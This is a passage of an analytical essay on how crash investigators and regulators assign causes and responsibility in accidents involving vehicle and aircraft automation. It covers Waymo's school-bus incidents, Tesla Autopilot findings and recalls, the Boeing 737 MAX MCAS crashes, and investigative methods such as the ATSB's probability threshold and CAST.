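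Quinn Emanuel's report is more damaging to Cruise than one might expect from a firm Cruise was paying, but its most favourable conclusion, on intent, is the one outsiders are least able to check. The state says it learned about the dragging from another government agency and then asked Cruise for the full video. If the agencies had not shared information, the first account might have gone uncorrected for much longer. Officials with the right to copy the recording themselves would not have needed to rely on a video call, or on somebody at Cruise deciding to mention the dragging.

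### Waymo and the school buses

The NTSB's current driverless cases concern Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, whose cars operate at Level 4 without a driver. Some of the best evidence in these cases comes from cameras that Waymo does not own. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo illegally passing a stopped school bus, according to The Robot Report. NHTSA opened an inquiry the next month. Schools in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*.

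The NTSB began its own investigation in early 2026. Its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident in Austin on 12 January. At about 7:55 a.m. an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then sent a human remote assistance agent in Michigan a query about whether this was "a school bus with active signals". The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles. Nobody was hurt.

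Two days after the board released these facts, the trade publication School Bus Fleet ran *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The NTSB had made no such determination. It had marked its account as preliminary and named no cause. The headline is an example of a moral crumple zone because it blames a human who was several states away.

The agent's answer was wrong, and the car might well have waited without it. But Waymo had already recalled its software in December for a defect that could make cars pass school buses "after initially slowing or stopping" (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). The car in Austin also stopped and then passed the bus. The board still has to explain what the agent could see, and why the software let a one-word answer override the flashing lights it had already stopped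 for.

The second investigation concerns a Waymo that hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January, after she ran out between stationary cars near her school. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes her injuries as minor. The car did not repeat the Cruise car's error, because it stayed where it stopped until a remote agent, who had called the emergency services, directed it to the kerb.

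By September 2026 the NTSB had not named a probable cause in either case. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman expected the Austin report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it between early 2027 and early 2028. The board has also taken an interest in another Austin incident, from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*.

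### What investigators examine instead of a driver

When a car has no driver, investigators can still ask what an attentive person would have done, but they have to put the question to the people who built and run the system. The Waymo that hit a child in Santa Monica was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone, alongside a queue of cars outside a school. School Bus Fleet reported that Waymo stressed the child had "suddenly entered the roadway". A careful driver might have hit her too, or might have gone more slowly because children were getting out of cars. If a careful driver would have gone more slowly, the fault lies in how Waymo set the car's speed near schools.

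The decision to release driving software serves much of the purpose of a driver's licence. Investigators can infer little about other drivers from one driver's mistake, but thousands of cars can run the same software and make the same mistake. Investigators therefore need to know who approved a version, what tests it had passed and which weaknesses the company had accepted. Uber, for example, had accepted a weakness in how its software handled jaywalking pedestrians. The NTSB has not yet reported how Waymo tested its cars' response to school buses.

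Companies also decide where and when the cars run. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating at school bus times, but the incident on 12 January shows that at least one car was still out during the morning bus run. The board could assess that choice the same way as Uber's choice to remove the second employee.

Like the Tempe operator, remote staff work for a company that trains and supervises them, but they depend on the information the car sends. Their workload, the picture on their screen and the wording of the question may affect their answers. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has raised concerns about how robotaxi companies use remote staff. Under the SAE definitions, remote staff who give advice are not driving, even when the advice is wrong.

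When a driverless car breaks a traffic law, the police have no driver to fine. In Austin and Atlanta, they cited Waymo after its cars illegally passed school buses (Education Week, 2026). A recall can do more than a citation because it changes the whole fleet at once, which is impossible with human drivers, some of whom passed the same buses. But a company can finish installing an update without fixing the problem. Waymo told NHTSA that it had completed its school bus update on 17 November 2025, and its cars were illegally passing school buses again in January.

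On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. It said most of the incidents it had identified came after the update. That is good evidence that the update did not solve the problem, but it doesn't show that the cars got worse. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA has not disclosed the total. Schools may also have looked harder for violations once the story was in the news. Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March, although schools were closed for part of that time.

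## How regulators come to share responsibility

Regulators usually judge whether a company has made its cars safe, as in NHTSA's inquiry into Waymo's school bus update. In 2020 the NTSB faulted the regulator too, listing NHTSA's inaction as a contributing factor in a fatal crash. Insurance Journal's *Tesla, Drivers, Regulators All to Blame for Fatal Crash, Says Safety Board* (2020) called this an "unusual step". The crash closely resembled the one in Williston, which the board had already investigated.

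### Delray Beach

At 6:17 a.m. on 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 was driving south on US Highway 441 in Delray Beach, Florida, with Autopilot on. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, a truck leaving a farm slowed for a stop sign but did not fully stop, then began to cross the highway at about 11 mph. The Tesla hit the side of the trailer at 69 mph without braking or swerving. The impact sheared off the car's roof and killed its driver. Levin (2019) reported in *Latest Fatal Tesla Crash Involves Autopilot System* that the driver had apparently not been steering for the last eight seconds before the crash.

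The probable cause begins almost exactly as it did for Williston, with the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. The board was harsher in its contributing factors, writing that Autopilot's design had let the driver disengage from driving and that Tesla had failed to limit the system to the conditions it was designed for. It added that NHTSA had failed to develop a way to verify that manufacturers built in such limits.

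According to Engadget's *NTSB criticizes Tesla Autopilot design in Model 3 crash report* (2020), traffic could enter this five-mile stretch of road from about 34 intersections and private driveways. Tesla had not designed Autopilot for such a road, but the missing limit meant the driver could still use it there. If the car had prevented this, he would have had to steer and might well have been looking ahead.

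The board did not name NHTSA in its Williston statement, but it then asked the agency for a method of verifying safeguards. In its Delray Beach statement, it cited the lack of that method as a failure, repeating its earlier recommendation almost word for word. The board has no published test for when to name a regulator, but it evidently considered who could have required the missing safeguard and whether anyone had asked them to.

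NHTSA's omission has the weakest causal link to the crash of any item on the list. The board made its request only about 18 months before the crash. To prevent the crash, NHTSA would have had to devise a method and use it to make Tesla change its software within that time, and the driver would still have had to see the truck soon enough. Under ICAO's looser definition, the omission counts if action by NHTSA would have made the crash less likely, which is plausible.

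The board also had a stake, since it was finding that someone had died partly because another agency did not take its advice. But NHTSA would be even less neutral in judging its own omissions, so if a statement of cause is to include a regulator, someone outside that regulator has to write it.

### Why NHTSA refused

NHTSA (2020) rejected the board's request in a letter of June 2020, three months after the board published its Delray Beach findings. The agency called the request "complex, resource-intensive, potentially impractical" and unlikely to change the technology on sale.

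NHTSA's reasons come largely from how American car regulation works. The agency writes safety standards, and manufacturers certify for themselves that their cars comply, without needing its approval before sale. The law requires each standard to be objective and practicable, and NHTSA doubted that it could write one for this purpose. The conditions a system is designed for include speed, road type, weather, light and traffic. Systems differ widely, and manufacturers can change them with a software update. If a system works only on mapped public roads, NHTSA can't use a track to test safely how it handles difficult situations.

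Under self-certification, the regulator's check can come late. Tesla certified that its Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, met all applicable standards, and began commercial service with the car in Austin on 3 September 2026. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency opened an audit of the certification that same day, partly to examine how much Tesla had relied on treating some standards as inapplicable.

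NHTSA preferred to rely on its authority over defects. If the agency finds that a design poses an unreasonable risk, it can act against it without first writing a test for every road and kind of weather. This is an advantage with technology that changes every few months. The drawback is that the evidence of a defect usually consists of crashes.

The refusal makes sense for weather and traffic, which are hard to specify in a test, but much less for road type, the condition that mattered in Delray Beach. Ford later restricted hands-free BlueCruise to mapped highways, and an inspector could check such a restriction by trying to switch the system on while driving on another road.

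After the Mountain View crash, the board had also asked NHTSA to evaluate Autopilot for defects. NHTSA wrote that Level 2 systems rely on a fully attentive driver and that it had not found a defect investigation warranted. It wanted this recommendation closed too.

### From refusal to recall

NHTSA opened an investigation of Autopilot the next year. By the time it closed the case in 2024, it had examined 956 crashes, InsideEVs reported, and sorted 467 of them into three categories. In one category, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to.

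In an NTSB investigation of a single crash, a driver's inattention counts mainly against the driver, but when a regulator sees it in many crashes involving the same system, it starts to count against the design. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's weak methods of keeping drivers engaged did not suit such a permissive system and led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which such misuse had apparently played a part. Its conclusion was a considerable change from 2020, when it had based its argument on the driver's duty to pay attention.

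On 12 December 2023, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla filed a recall of every model it had made with any version of Autopilot. According to NHTSA, Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls might, in certain circumstances, be insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars (98.8%), according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

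That figure shows only how many cars have the new software. In 2024 NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. A preliminary count found 20 crashes of cars that already had it. When NHTSA's engineers tested the new software with the cabin camera obscured, they found no difference from the old version in when the warnings began. The crashes alone are weak evidence that the fix was inadequate, because nobody expected the recall to prevent every crash and the count does not include how far the cars had driven. The test result is more worrying, though it covers only the condition in which the camera can't help.

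### The investigations still under way

NHTSA has since taken up Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving, and Ford's BlueCruise.

| Subject | Vehicles | Reported events | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Self-Driving in poor visibility | 2.4 million at first, later 3.2 million | 9 crashes, 1 of them fatal | Engineering analysis since March 2026 |
| Full Self-Driving and traffic violations | 2.88 million | 58 incidents, including 14 crashes | Preliminary evaluation, opened October 2025 |
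| BlueCruise | 129,222 | 2 fatal crashes | Engineering analysis since January 2025 |

An engineering analysis is the second, deeper stage of a defect investigation. CBT News' *NHTSA escalates probe into Ford’s BlueCruise following fatal crashes* describes it as a prerequisite for a possible recall decision. NHTSA was still investigating BlueCruise in March 2026, more than a year after starting its engineering analysis. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes*, reported Ford's defence that BlueCruise is a convenience feature designed "in accordance with industry standards". Later that month, the NTSB found that no comprehensive guidelines or industry best practices existed for such systems.

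The traffic cases include cars that ran red lights or changed lanes into oncoming traffic. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) reported 23 people injured. In March 2026, Electrek reported that NHTSA was separately investigating how Tesla reports its crashes.

The visibility investigation shows most clearly how NHTSA works. In mid-2021, Tesla began dropping radar and relying on cameras alone, and it added software meant to detect when the cameras could not see properly. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software failed to detect common conditions such as glare, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) adds that Tesla began work on an update on 28 June 2024. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

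In July 2026 NHTSA (2026) demanded more records from Tesla, including emails and test results related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". It also asked for the miles driven each month with each system on. In 2017 the NTSB had asked for every manufacturer to report such mileage routinely. NHTSA now has to request it from one company at a time, after there have been enough crashes to justify an investigation.

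NHTSA learned of the nine crashes mostly through its 2021 crash-reporting order, the Standing General Order. Tesla reported the fatal one on 27 June 2024, seven months after the crash and the day before it started work on the update. At the time, the order required manufacturers to report a death within one day of learning of it, but NHTSA does not say when Tesla learned of this one. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its internal data had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes Tesla may have under-reported them.

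In June 2025 NHTSA replaced that one-day deadline, which had also covered hospital cases and crashes involving vulnerable road users, with the current five days. A few extra days seem unlikely to matter much to a defect investigation that takes years. The change did not address the bigger problem of crashes that manufacturers never learn about.

### What became of the board's requests

The NTSB sent its 2017 requests to carmakers as well as to the government. A board spokesman told Claims Journal (2020) that most recipients answer within 90 days, and Volkswagen, Nissan and BMW had all explained how their systems kept drivers engaged. Tesla had still not formally replied when Homendy wrote to Elon Musk in October 2021, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*. By then Tesla was letting customers test Full Self-Driving on public roads. PBS reported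 that Homendy objected to Tesla doing so "without first addressing the very design shortcomings" behind three fatal crashes.

| Request | Response | The board's classification |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, six carmakers: restrict systems to suitable conditions and monitor drivers better | Five replied; Tesla had not by October 2021 | On monitoring: open, acceptable for five and unacceptable for one |
| 2017, NHTSA: verify those restrictions | Refused in 2020 | No closure listed |
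| 2017, Department of Transportation and NHTSA: three requests on data | Crash reporting from 2021, but no rule on recording automation | Closed in 2026 as unacceptable |
| 2020, NHTSA: evaluate Autopilot for defects | Declined at first, then investigated | Open, acceptable |
| 2020, NHTSA: set driver monitoring standards and then require them | Research, but no standard | Closed in 2026 as acceptable and superseded |

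NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists seven requests to federal agencies about partial automation, shown in the last four rows. One of them, the evaluation of Autopilot, has produced roughly what the board wanted, and the crash-reporting order partly met another. That is a poor record, but seven requests about one new technology are not enough to estimate how often recipients adopt the board's recommendations in general.

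An overall adoption rate would be hard to interpret anyway. If it counted "acceptable" closures as successes, it would include the board's requests for driver monitoring standards, which the board closed that way because NHTSA was doing relevant research, although no standard exists. The rate would also miss any influence on companies that received no requests. The board never sent its 2017 requests to Ford, which did not make Level 2 cars at the time. Ford later built in a camera and map restrictions of the kind the board had recommended to others, though it may have had its own reasons.

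Some requests also take effect very slowly. In 2015 the board asked NHTSA to test collision avoidance systems at high speeds. In May 2024 NHTSA issued a standard that requires automatic emergency braking to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph. Most new vehicles must comply by September 2029, fourteen years after the request. The standard's advantage over a recall is that it will apply to every manufacturer, including those whose cars have not yet crashed.

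### The 2026 recommendations

In its BlueCruise report, the NTSB criticised NHTSA in several findings but did not name it in either statement of cause. Some of the failures it criticised could not have caused the crashes. A rule on recording data would only have helped the investigators, and NHTSA's deadline for the alcohol-detection rule was November 2024, eight months after the Philadelphia driver hit the two cars.

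The lack of federal guidance is a harder case. The board found that it had "led to safety-critical design gaps", including failures to make safety features work together. Ford's poorly integrated speed control is such a gap, and the board listed it as a contributing factor in Philadelphia. By its reasoning in Delray Beach, the board could perhaps have listed the lack of guidance too. One difference is that NHTSA had ignored a specific request before the Delray Beach crash, whereas the board first asked for these guidelines in 2026. The board does not say whether this is why it left out the lack of guidance.

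In letters of 14 April 2026, the NTSB asked the Department of Transportation for comprehensive guidelines on partial automation. The guidelines would cover how emergency braking, speed control and driver monitoring work together, how designs can keep drivers engaged, and how fast a car may go with the automation on. The department's existing policy on automated vehicles covers only Levels 3 to 5, and partial automation is Level 2.

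The board asked NHTSA to require new cars with partial automation to monitor drivers closely enough to catch the kinds of inattention that Ford's system had missed in both crashes. Its other requests to NHTSA concerned crash notification, data recording and alcohol detection.

Guidelines are a modest request after nine years, since a manufacturer could ignore them. But the board argues that NHTSA's voluntary guidelines on in-car displays became an accepted reference for the industry. The requested guidelines would also give future investigators a standard for judging a design, which the board lacked when it assessed Ford's.

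The board asked for replies within 90 days, which made them due by 13 July. No reply from the department or NHTSA appears to be public.

### Publicity and compulsion

The board applies pressure mainly through publicity. It puts its correspondence about recommendations on the public record, and it told Ford that it would treat a reply marked confidential as no reply. When the board presented the BlueCruise findings, Homendy said in an NTSB press statement that "we cannot take a 'hands off' approach to hands-free driving technology". Publicity works best on an organisation that minds being criticised. Tesla ignored the board's 2017 requests for at least four years, and its cars sold well during that time.

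NHTSA can force a company to produce documents and recall cars, but outsiders often can't see the evidence. In 2021 Tesla asked the agency to keep the company's answers about Autopilot secret. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) identified three more deaths from the crash-reporting database, where redactions limit what the public can learn about them.

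The board's power to recommend and NHTSA's power to regulate may work best in sequence. The board asked NHTSA to examine Autopilot in 2020. NHTSA declined at first but later examined it, and Tesla recalled two million cars. The change of administration in January 2021 and continuing crashes may also explain NHTSA's reversal. At most, the board's published findings probably made it harder for NHTSA to keep attributing these crashes to careless drivers.

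The board has no comparable partner when the regulator fails to act. It can name NHTSA in a statement of cause, as it did after Delray Beach, but NHTSA can still refuse to act, as it did three months later. Congress can order a rule, but the rule may still be late, as the missed deadline on alcohol detection shows.

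## Why investigators of the same kind of crash reach different conclusions

The NTSB chose to name NHTSA in its statement on the Delray Beach crash, but a board with another method might have left the regulator out or given it more weight. Two airliner crashes allow a fairly direct comparison of methods. Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, after the same automatic function, responding to one faulty sensor on each plane, had repeatedly pushed their noses down. Each country investigated its own crash, and American investigators took part in both, but the resulting statements of cause differ a great deal.

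### How MCAS worked

Boeing named the function MCAS, for Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and when the plane was already flying nose-high they tended to push the nose up further. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how it operated on the planes Boeing first delivered:

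1. Sensors on the left and right of the plane measured the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A high reading from either one was enough to trigger MCAS.
2. If the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the angle exceeded a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down.
3. When the angle fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.
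4. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with electric trim switches on their control wheels. If the reading was still too high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Lowering the nose lowers the angle, so the loop ends by itself if the sensor is working. If the sensor is stuck at a high reading, the loop continues no matter how far the nose drops.

On Lion Air flight 610, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots did not fully counter its last few movements of the stabiliser, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On the plane's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault. Their captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's motor, and the crew trimmed by hand until they landed.

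The Ethiopian Airlines pilots also used the cutout switches. The left sensor on flight 302 had jumped to 74.5 degrees just after take-off, 59 degrees above the right one. When MCAS activated, the captain trimmed the nose up for only two seconds. After it activated again, he trimmed for nine seconds, and the first officer then used the switches. This stopped MCAS but also disabled the electric trim while the stabiliser was still set too far nose-down. The pilots had to pull back with around 100 pounds of force to stay level, and the first officer could not turn the manual trim wheel.

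The recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, so somebody had evidently reconnected the motor. MCAS activated again five seconds later. The plane dived into a field and all 157 people aboard died.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

In September 2019, before either country had finished its investigation, the NTSB examined how Boeing had judged the danger of MCAS activating when it shouldn't. Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, act immediately to trim away the extra force on the controls, and follow a memorised procedure if the movement continued. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, allowed these assumptions. Boeing relied on them to class the hazard as "major", which ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic".

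Boeing tested the hazard with pilots in a simulator, but only by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. It did not simulate the faulty sensor, which on the real flights also set off the stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The real crews therefore had to diagnose several problems at once instead of the single one given to the test pilots. On the three flights with the fault, each crew responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

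The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts might affect pilots. Its seven recommendations to the FAA included checking other airliners for the same weakness and developing better ways to test assumptions about pilots. Much the same reasoning supports blaming a car's design when its driver stops watching the road. But the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that the board had not analysed the pilots' actions, according to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*.

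The FAA also delegates many of its certification checks to employees of the manufacturer. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the MAX criticised conflicts of interest, fragmented oversight of MCAS and a history of FAA bias in Boeing's favour. It also described a plan at Boeing to downplay MCAS. A congressional committee exists partly to hold agencies and companies to account, so it can make accusations that a safety board would avoid. Some of the evidence is damaging however it is worded. Global News' *Boeing contemplated system redesign before fatal crashes* reported that Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed before the crashes how bad data from one sensor could trigger MCAS repeatedly, and had considered a redesign.

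### Indonesia's list and Ethiopia's single cause

Indonesia's board named no probable cause in its final report on Lion Air 610, published in October 2019. It listed nine contributing factors, unranked, which concerned the design of MCAS, the pilots and the airline's maintenance. According to the summary in AVweb's *Lion Air*, nobody had detected that the sensor was miscalibrated, and the crew had worked together poorly while alerts overwhelmed them. The board's definition of a contributing factor, quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), is much the same as ICAO's.

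A board that lists factors without ranking them avoids the kind of decision the NTSB had to make for the Philadelphia crash, but readers can still rank the factors themselves. Cranfield University, for example, told its readers that the Indonesian investigators had found Boeing to be the catalyst for the other factors.

The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), published nearly four years after the crash, gives a single probable cause. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, that cause was repeated nose-down commands from MCAS after a false sensor reading. The report's ten contributing factors all concern Boeing's design, hazard analysis, training material or failure to answer the airline's questions.

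The American and French boards had taken part in the investigation, and both objected. Annex 13 gave them the right to comment on a draft and to have their comments appended if the investigating state did not adopt them. Ethiopia left the American comments out, so the NTSB (2022) published them itself. Homendy also complained that it was "unprecedented" for her board not to see the final version before its release, according to The Jakarta Post's *NTSB rebukes Ethiopia over Boeing 737 MAX report* (2023). France's board, the BEA, then published its own comments.

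| | Ethiopia | United States | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS | The only probable cause | Where the accident began | One part of the chain of events |
| Crew | In the analysis, but not among the causes or factors | A causal factor: inadequate use of electric trim and control of thrust | Four proposed contributing factors, mostly from before or just after MCAS activated |
| Airline | Not a factor | Contributing: did not prepare its crews for the fault | Contributing: sent out information on MCAS without checking that pilots understood it |
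| Damage to the sensor | An electrical fault | A foreign object | A foreign object, most likely a bird |

The BEA focused on the minute or so before MCAS first activated. The stick shaker should have prompted the pilots to disconnect the autopilot and the autothrottle, which controls engine power automatically. Instead, the captain tried three times to engage the autopilot, and the engines stayed at take-off power for the rest of the flight. The plane exceeded its maximum speed. In the BEA's view, the excess speed and the lack of trim made the forces on the controls unmanageable. It also wanted to know why the crew had acted this way, given their training, and it thought the first officer, who had only about 300 hours of flying experience, was overwhelmed from the start.

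AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reproduces passages in which Ethiopia's investigators offered some explanations for the captain's actions. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about a sensor failure "that can occur during manual flight only". The captain may have read this to mean that the autopilot would solve the problem. He would have been partly right, since MCAS did not work with the autopilot on, but the faulty sensor reading affected the autopilot too. His two-second trim input was also about the length pilots normally use.

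One set of tests conflicted with the BEA's view of the effect of speed. The hand wheel was extremely hard to turn at 220 knots as well as at 340, as long as the captain kept pulling on the column. If that is right, reducing thrust would have helped less than the BEA supposed.

The objection that Ethiopia said too little about the crew seems sound. Better trimming would have made the crash less likely, which is all that ICAO's definition of a contributing factor requires. The earlier Lion Air crew had also shown that the fault was survivable. Simulator crews found it instinctive to trim as much as they needed, although they knew they were re-enacting flight 302. But the NTSB's wish to make the crew's handling a causal factor is hard to reconcile with its 2019 findings. If Boeing could not reasonably expect an immediate and correct response amid so many alerts, the design is partly responsible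 for the lack of one.

Each of these investigators had some stake in the findings. Ethiopia's bureau answers to the transport ministry, and the state owns the airline. The NTSB represented the country where the plane was designed, built and certified. France is home to Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, so the French board had less reason to shift attention from Boeing to the pilots. The French board's agreement with the NTSB is therefore better evidence of a gap in the Ethiopian report than the NTSB's protest.

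### How sure an investigator has to be

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) states its standard for including a factor more precisely than the boards above. According to ATSB's *Investigation report terminology*, a contributing factor must pass a test for existence (did it happen?) and a test for influence (did it matter?). It passes the second if, without it, any of the following is true:

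- The accident would probably not have happened.
- The consequences would probably have been less serious.
- Another contributing factor would probably not have existed.

Bills (2007), the bureau's executive director, defined "probably" as a likelihood of more than 66%. Indonesia's definition covers more factors because it includes anything that made the accident even slightly more likely.

An explicit threshold would have been useful in the Philadelphia case, where the NTSB inferred from thin evidence that the driver relied too much on BlueCruise. An Australian investigator would have had to decide whether that inference was more than 66% likely to be right, and might well have left it out. Investigators must still judge that probability because nobody can measure it, but the threshold makes them apply the same standard to a driver as to a manufacturer.

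*Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations*, the ATSB's account of its method, calls the third part of the test a "link-by-link" approach, because a factor can qualify through its effect on another factor without being tested against the accident itself. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the FAA's guidance led Boeing to leave the alerts out of its tests, the same chance that the untested alerts then confused the crew, and the same chance that the confusion then led to the crash. Every factor qualifies. But if the guidance could have contributed only through this chain, the probability that it did is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. An investigator who tested the guidance directly against the crash would exclude it.

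The approach therefore makes it easier to include regulators and managers, who are usually several links away from the crash. The bureau says the approach suits investigations that aim to prevent future accidents, as opposed to those that aim to determine responsibility. Australia's aviation regulator objected to the model and the standard of proof after the bureau used them to investigate a 2005 crash near Lockhart River, Queensland, that killed 15 people. AeroSafety World (2008) reported that the head of a government review and a state coroner each found most of the criticism unwarranted.

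### Studying a risk instead of a crash

The Dutch Safety Board can avoid dividing responsibility for a single crash by investigating a whole class of risk. In November 2019 it published *Who is in control?*, the result of two years' work on driver assistance systems that drew on accident investigations and earlier research. Connected Automated Driving's summary, also titled *Who is in control?*, gives the main finding as manufacturers putting these systems on the road before they are fully mature and continuing to develop them there. Drivers often don't understand why the car reacts or fails to react.

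NL Times' *Gov't, car industry too focused on self-driving cars, not enough on safety* (2019) reported the board's view that governments, carmakers and experts were so focused on future self-driving cars that they neglected systems already in about half of new cars. Pitane Blue adds that the board found government requirements poorly suited to such systems and thought too little was being learned from accidents. Berends' *Who is in control?* (2020), a presentation of the study, lists slower responses and reduced alertness among the effects of the driver's new role and calls for foolproof design.

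Much of this matches what the NTSB found in individual crashes, but the Dutch board could make the point without deciding whether to name a drunk driver or a carmaker first. It could also address recommendations to European authorities, who set most of the rules for Dutch cars. But a study of this kind can't establish how much immature software or a driver's ignorance mattered in any particular crash, so a manufacturer can more easily accept the general point and deny that it applies to its own cars.

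### Asking why each level of control failed

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST), a method that does not search for a main cause. It treats an accident as a failure of control. Pilots control a plane, an airline controls how it trains its pilots, and a regulator controls what a manufacturer may sell. Each needs accurate information about what it controls.

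The analyst first establishes the events and draws these levels as a diagram. For each level, the analyst then asks what it was responsible for, what it did, what the people there believed, and why their actions made sense to them at the time. The last steps are to look for weaknesses that affect several levels, such as poor communication, and to propose changes. A very short version for flight 302 might look like this:

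| Level | Responsibility | False information or belief | Why it went uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS | Limit the angle of the nose | The left sensor's reading | Boeing did not make it compare the two sensors |
| Pilots | Control path, trim and speed | Perhaps that the plane was too slow | The stick shaker and the captain's display both indicated this, and no alert identified the bad sensor |
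| Ethiopian Airlines | Prepare its pilots | Perhaps that they had understood the bulletin | Its electronic document system did not test understanding |
| Boeing | Design a safe plane | That pilots would respond at once and correctly | Its simulator tests left out the other alerts |
| FAA | Check the design | That Boeing's assessment covered the hazard | It allowed the assumption, and its oversight of MCAS was fragmented |

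The table suggests that failings the competing reports mostly treat as separate are connected. After Lion Air, Boeing and the FAA relied on written instructions to prevent another crash. The airline had to pass those instructions on to its pilots, and somebody had to find out whether they had worked. The French board criticised the airline for not checking what its pilots understood, while Ethiopia's investigators criticised Boeing for not answering the airline's questions about MCAS. In CAST these are two breaks in the same channel, one on the way down to the pilots and one on the way back up to Boeing, and criticising one party does not excuse the other.

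CAST is expensive, though, because investigators would need internal records and interviews from two companies and a regulator in different countries to fill in the table properly. The column on beliefs is the most useful and the easiest to get wrong, especially when the pilots are dead. The method also has no equivalent of the Australian 66% threshold, so an analyst can list a weakness at every level without showing that any of them made much difference. Someone with money for only one repair would still have to rank the weaknesses.

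### The study the Dutch board did not publish

Another dispute about a Boeing 737 concerned how a board handled its own expert's work. On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951 was approaching Amsterdam when its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, read minus 8 feet. The autothrottle reduced thrust as if the plane were about to touch down (Dutch Safety Board, 2010), while the autopilot raised the nose to keep the plane on its descent path. The plane lost speed and crashed short of the runway, killing nine people.

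The board attributed the crash to "a convergence of circumstances", as quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation. Air traffic controllers had brought the plane in high and close to the runway, the altimeter had failed, and the crew had not followed standard procedures. In particular, the crew had neglected signs that they should abandon the landing.

The board had also commissioned a study of the crew from Sidney Dekker, a human factors specialist. In *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, Dekker (2009) called the event an "automation surprise" and wrote of "buggy mental models", meaning pilots' mistaken ideas of how their automation works. According to extracts in *NYT*, a thread on a pilots' forum, he found that the evidence did not support a breakdown in cooperation between the pilots, and that the airline's 737 training was at least as long as the industry standard. He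 also objected to Boeing's advice after the crash, which he thought told pilots to "stare harder" at their machine while leaving a "single failure pathway in place".

The board did not publish Dekker's study until January 2020, the day after The New York Times described it. By then two more Boeing planes had crashed, each after a single sensor failed. Dekker told reporters that the 2009 crash was "a sentinel event that was never taken seriously". According to the Times article *A Decade Later, Dutch Officials Publish a Study Critical of Boeing*, the board's 2010 report had excluded or played down the study's key findings. Hürriyet Daily News' *2009 airliner crash probe only told half story* adds that the board removed or amended them after pushback from an American team of safety officials and Boeing representatives.

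The board's best defence is that its 2010 findings publicly described how one faulty altimeter had made the autothrottle cut the power, so Boeing and the FAA had the most important fact years before the MAX flew. A board may also disagree with a consultant, and Dekker is well known for arguing that hindsight makes investigators too hard on crews. Publishing his study in 2010 probably would not have prevented the MAX crashes. But because the board kept the study secret, readers could not judge whether it had rejected his conclusions on the evidence or given way to Boeing. It released the study only after a newspaper had reported on it, which made it look more likely that the board had given way.

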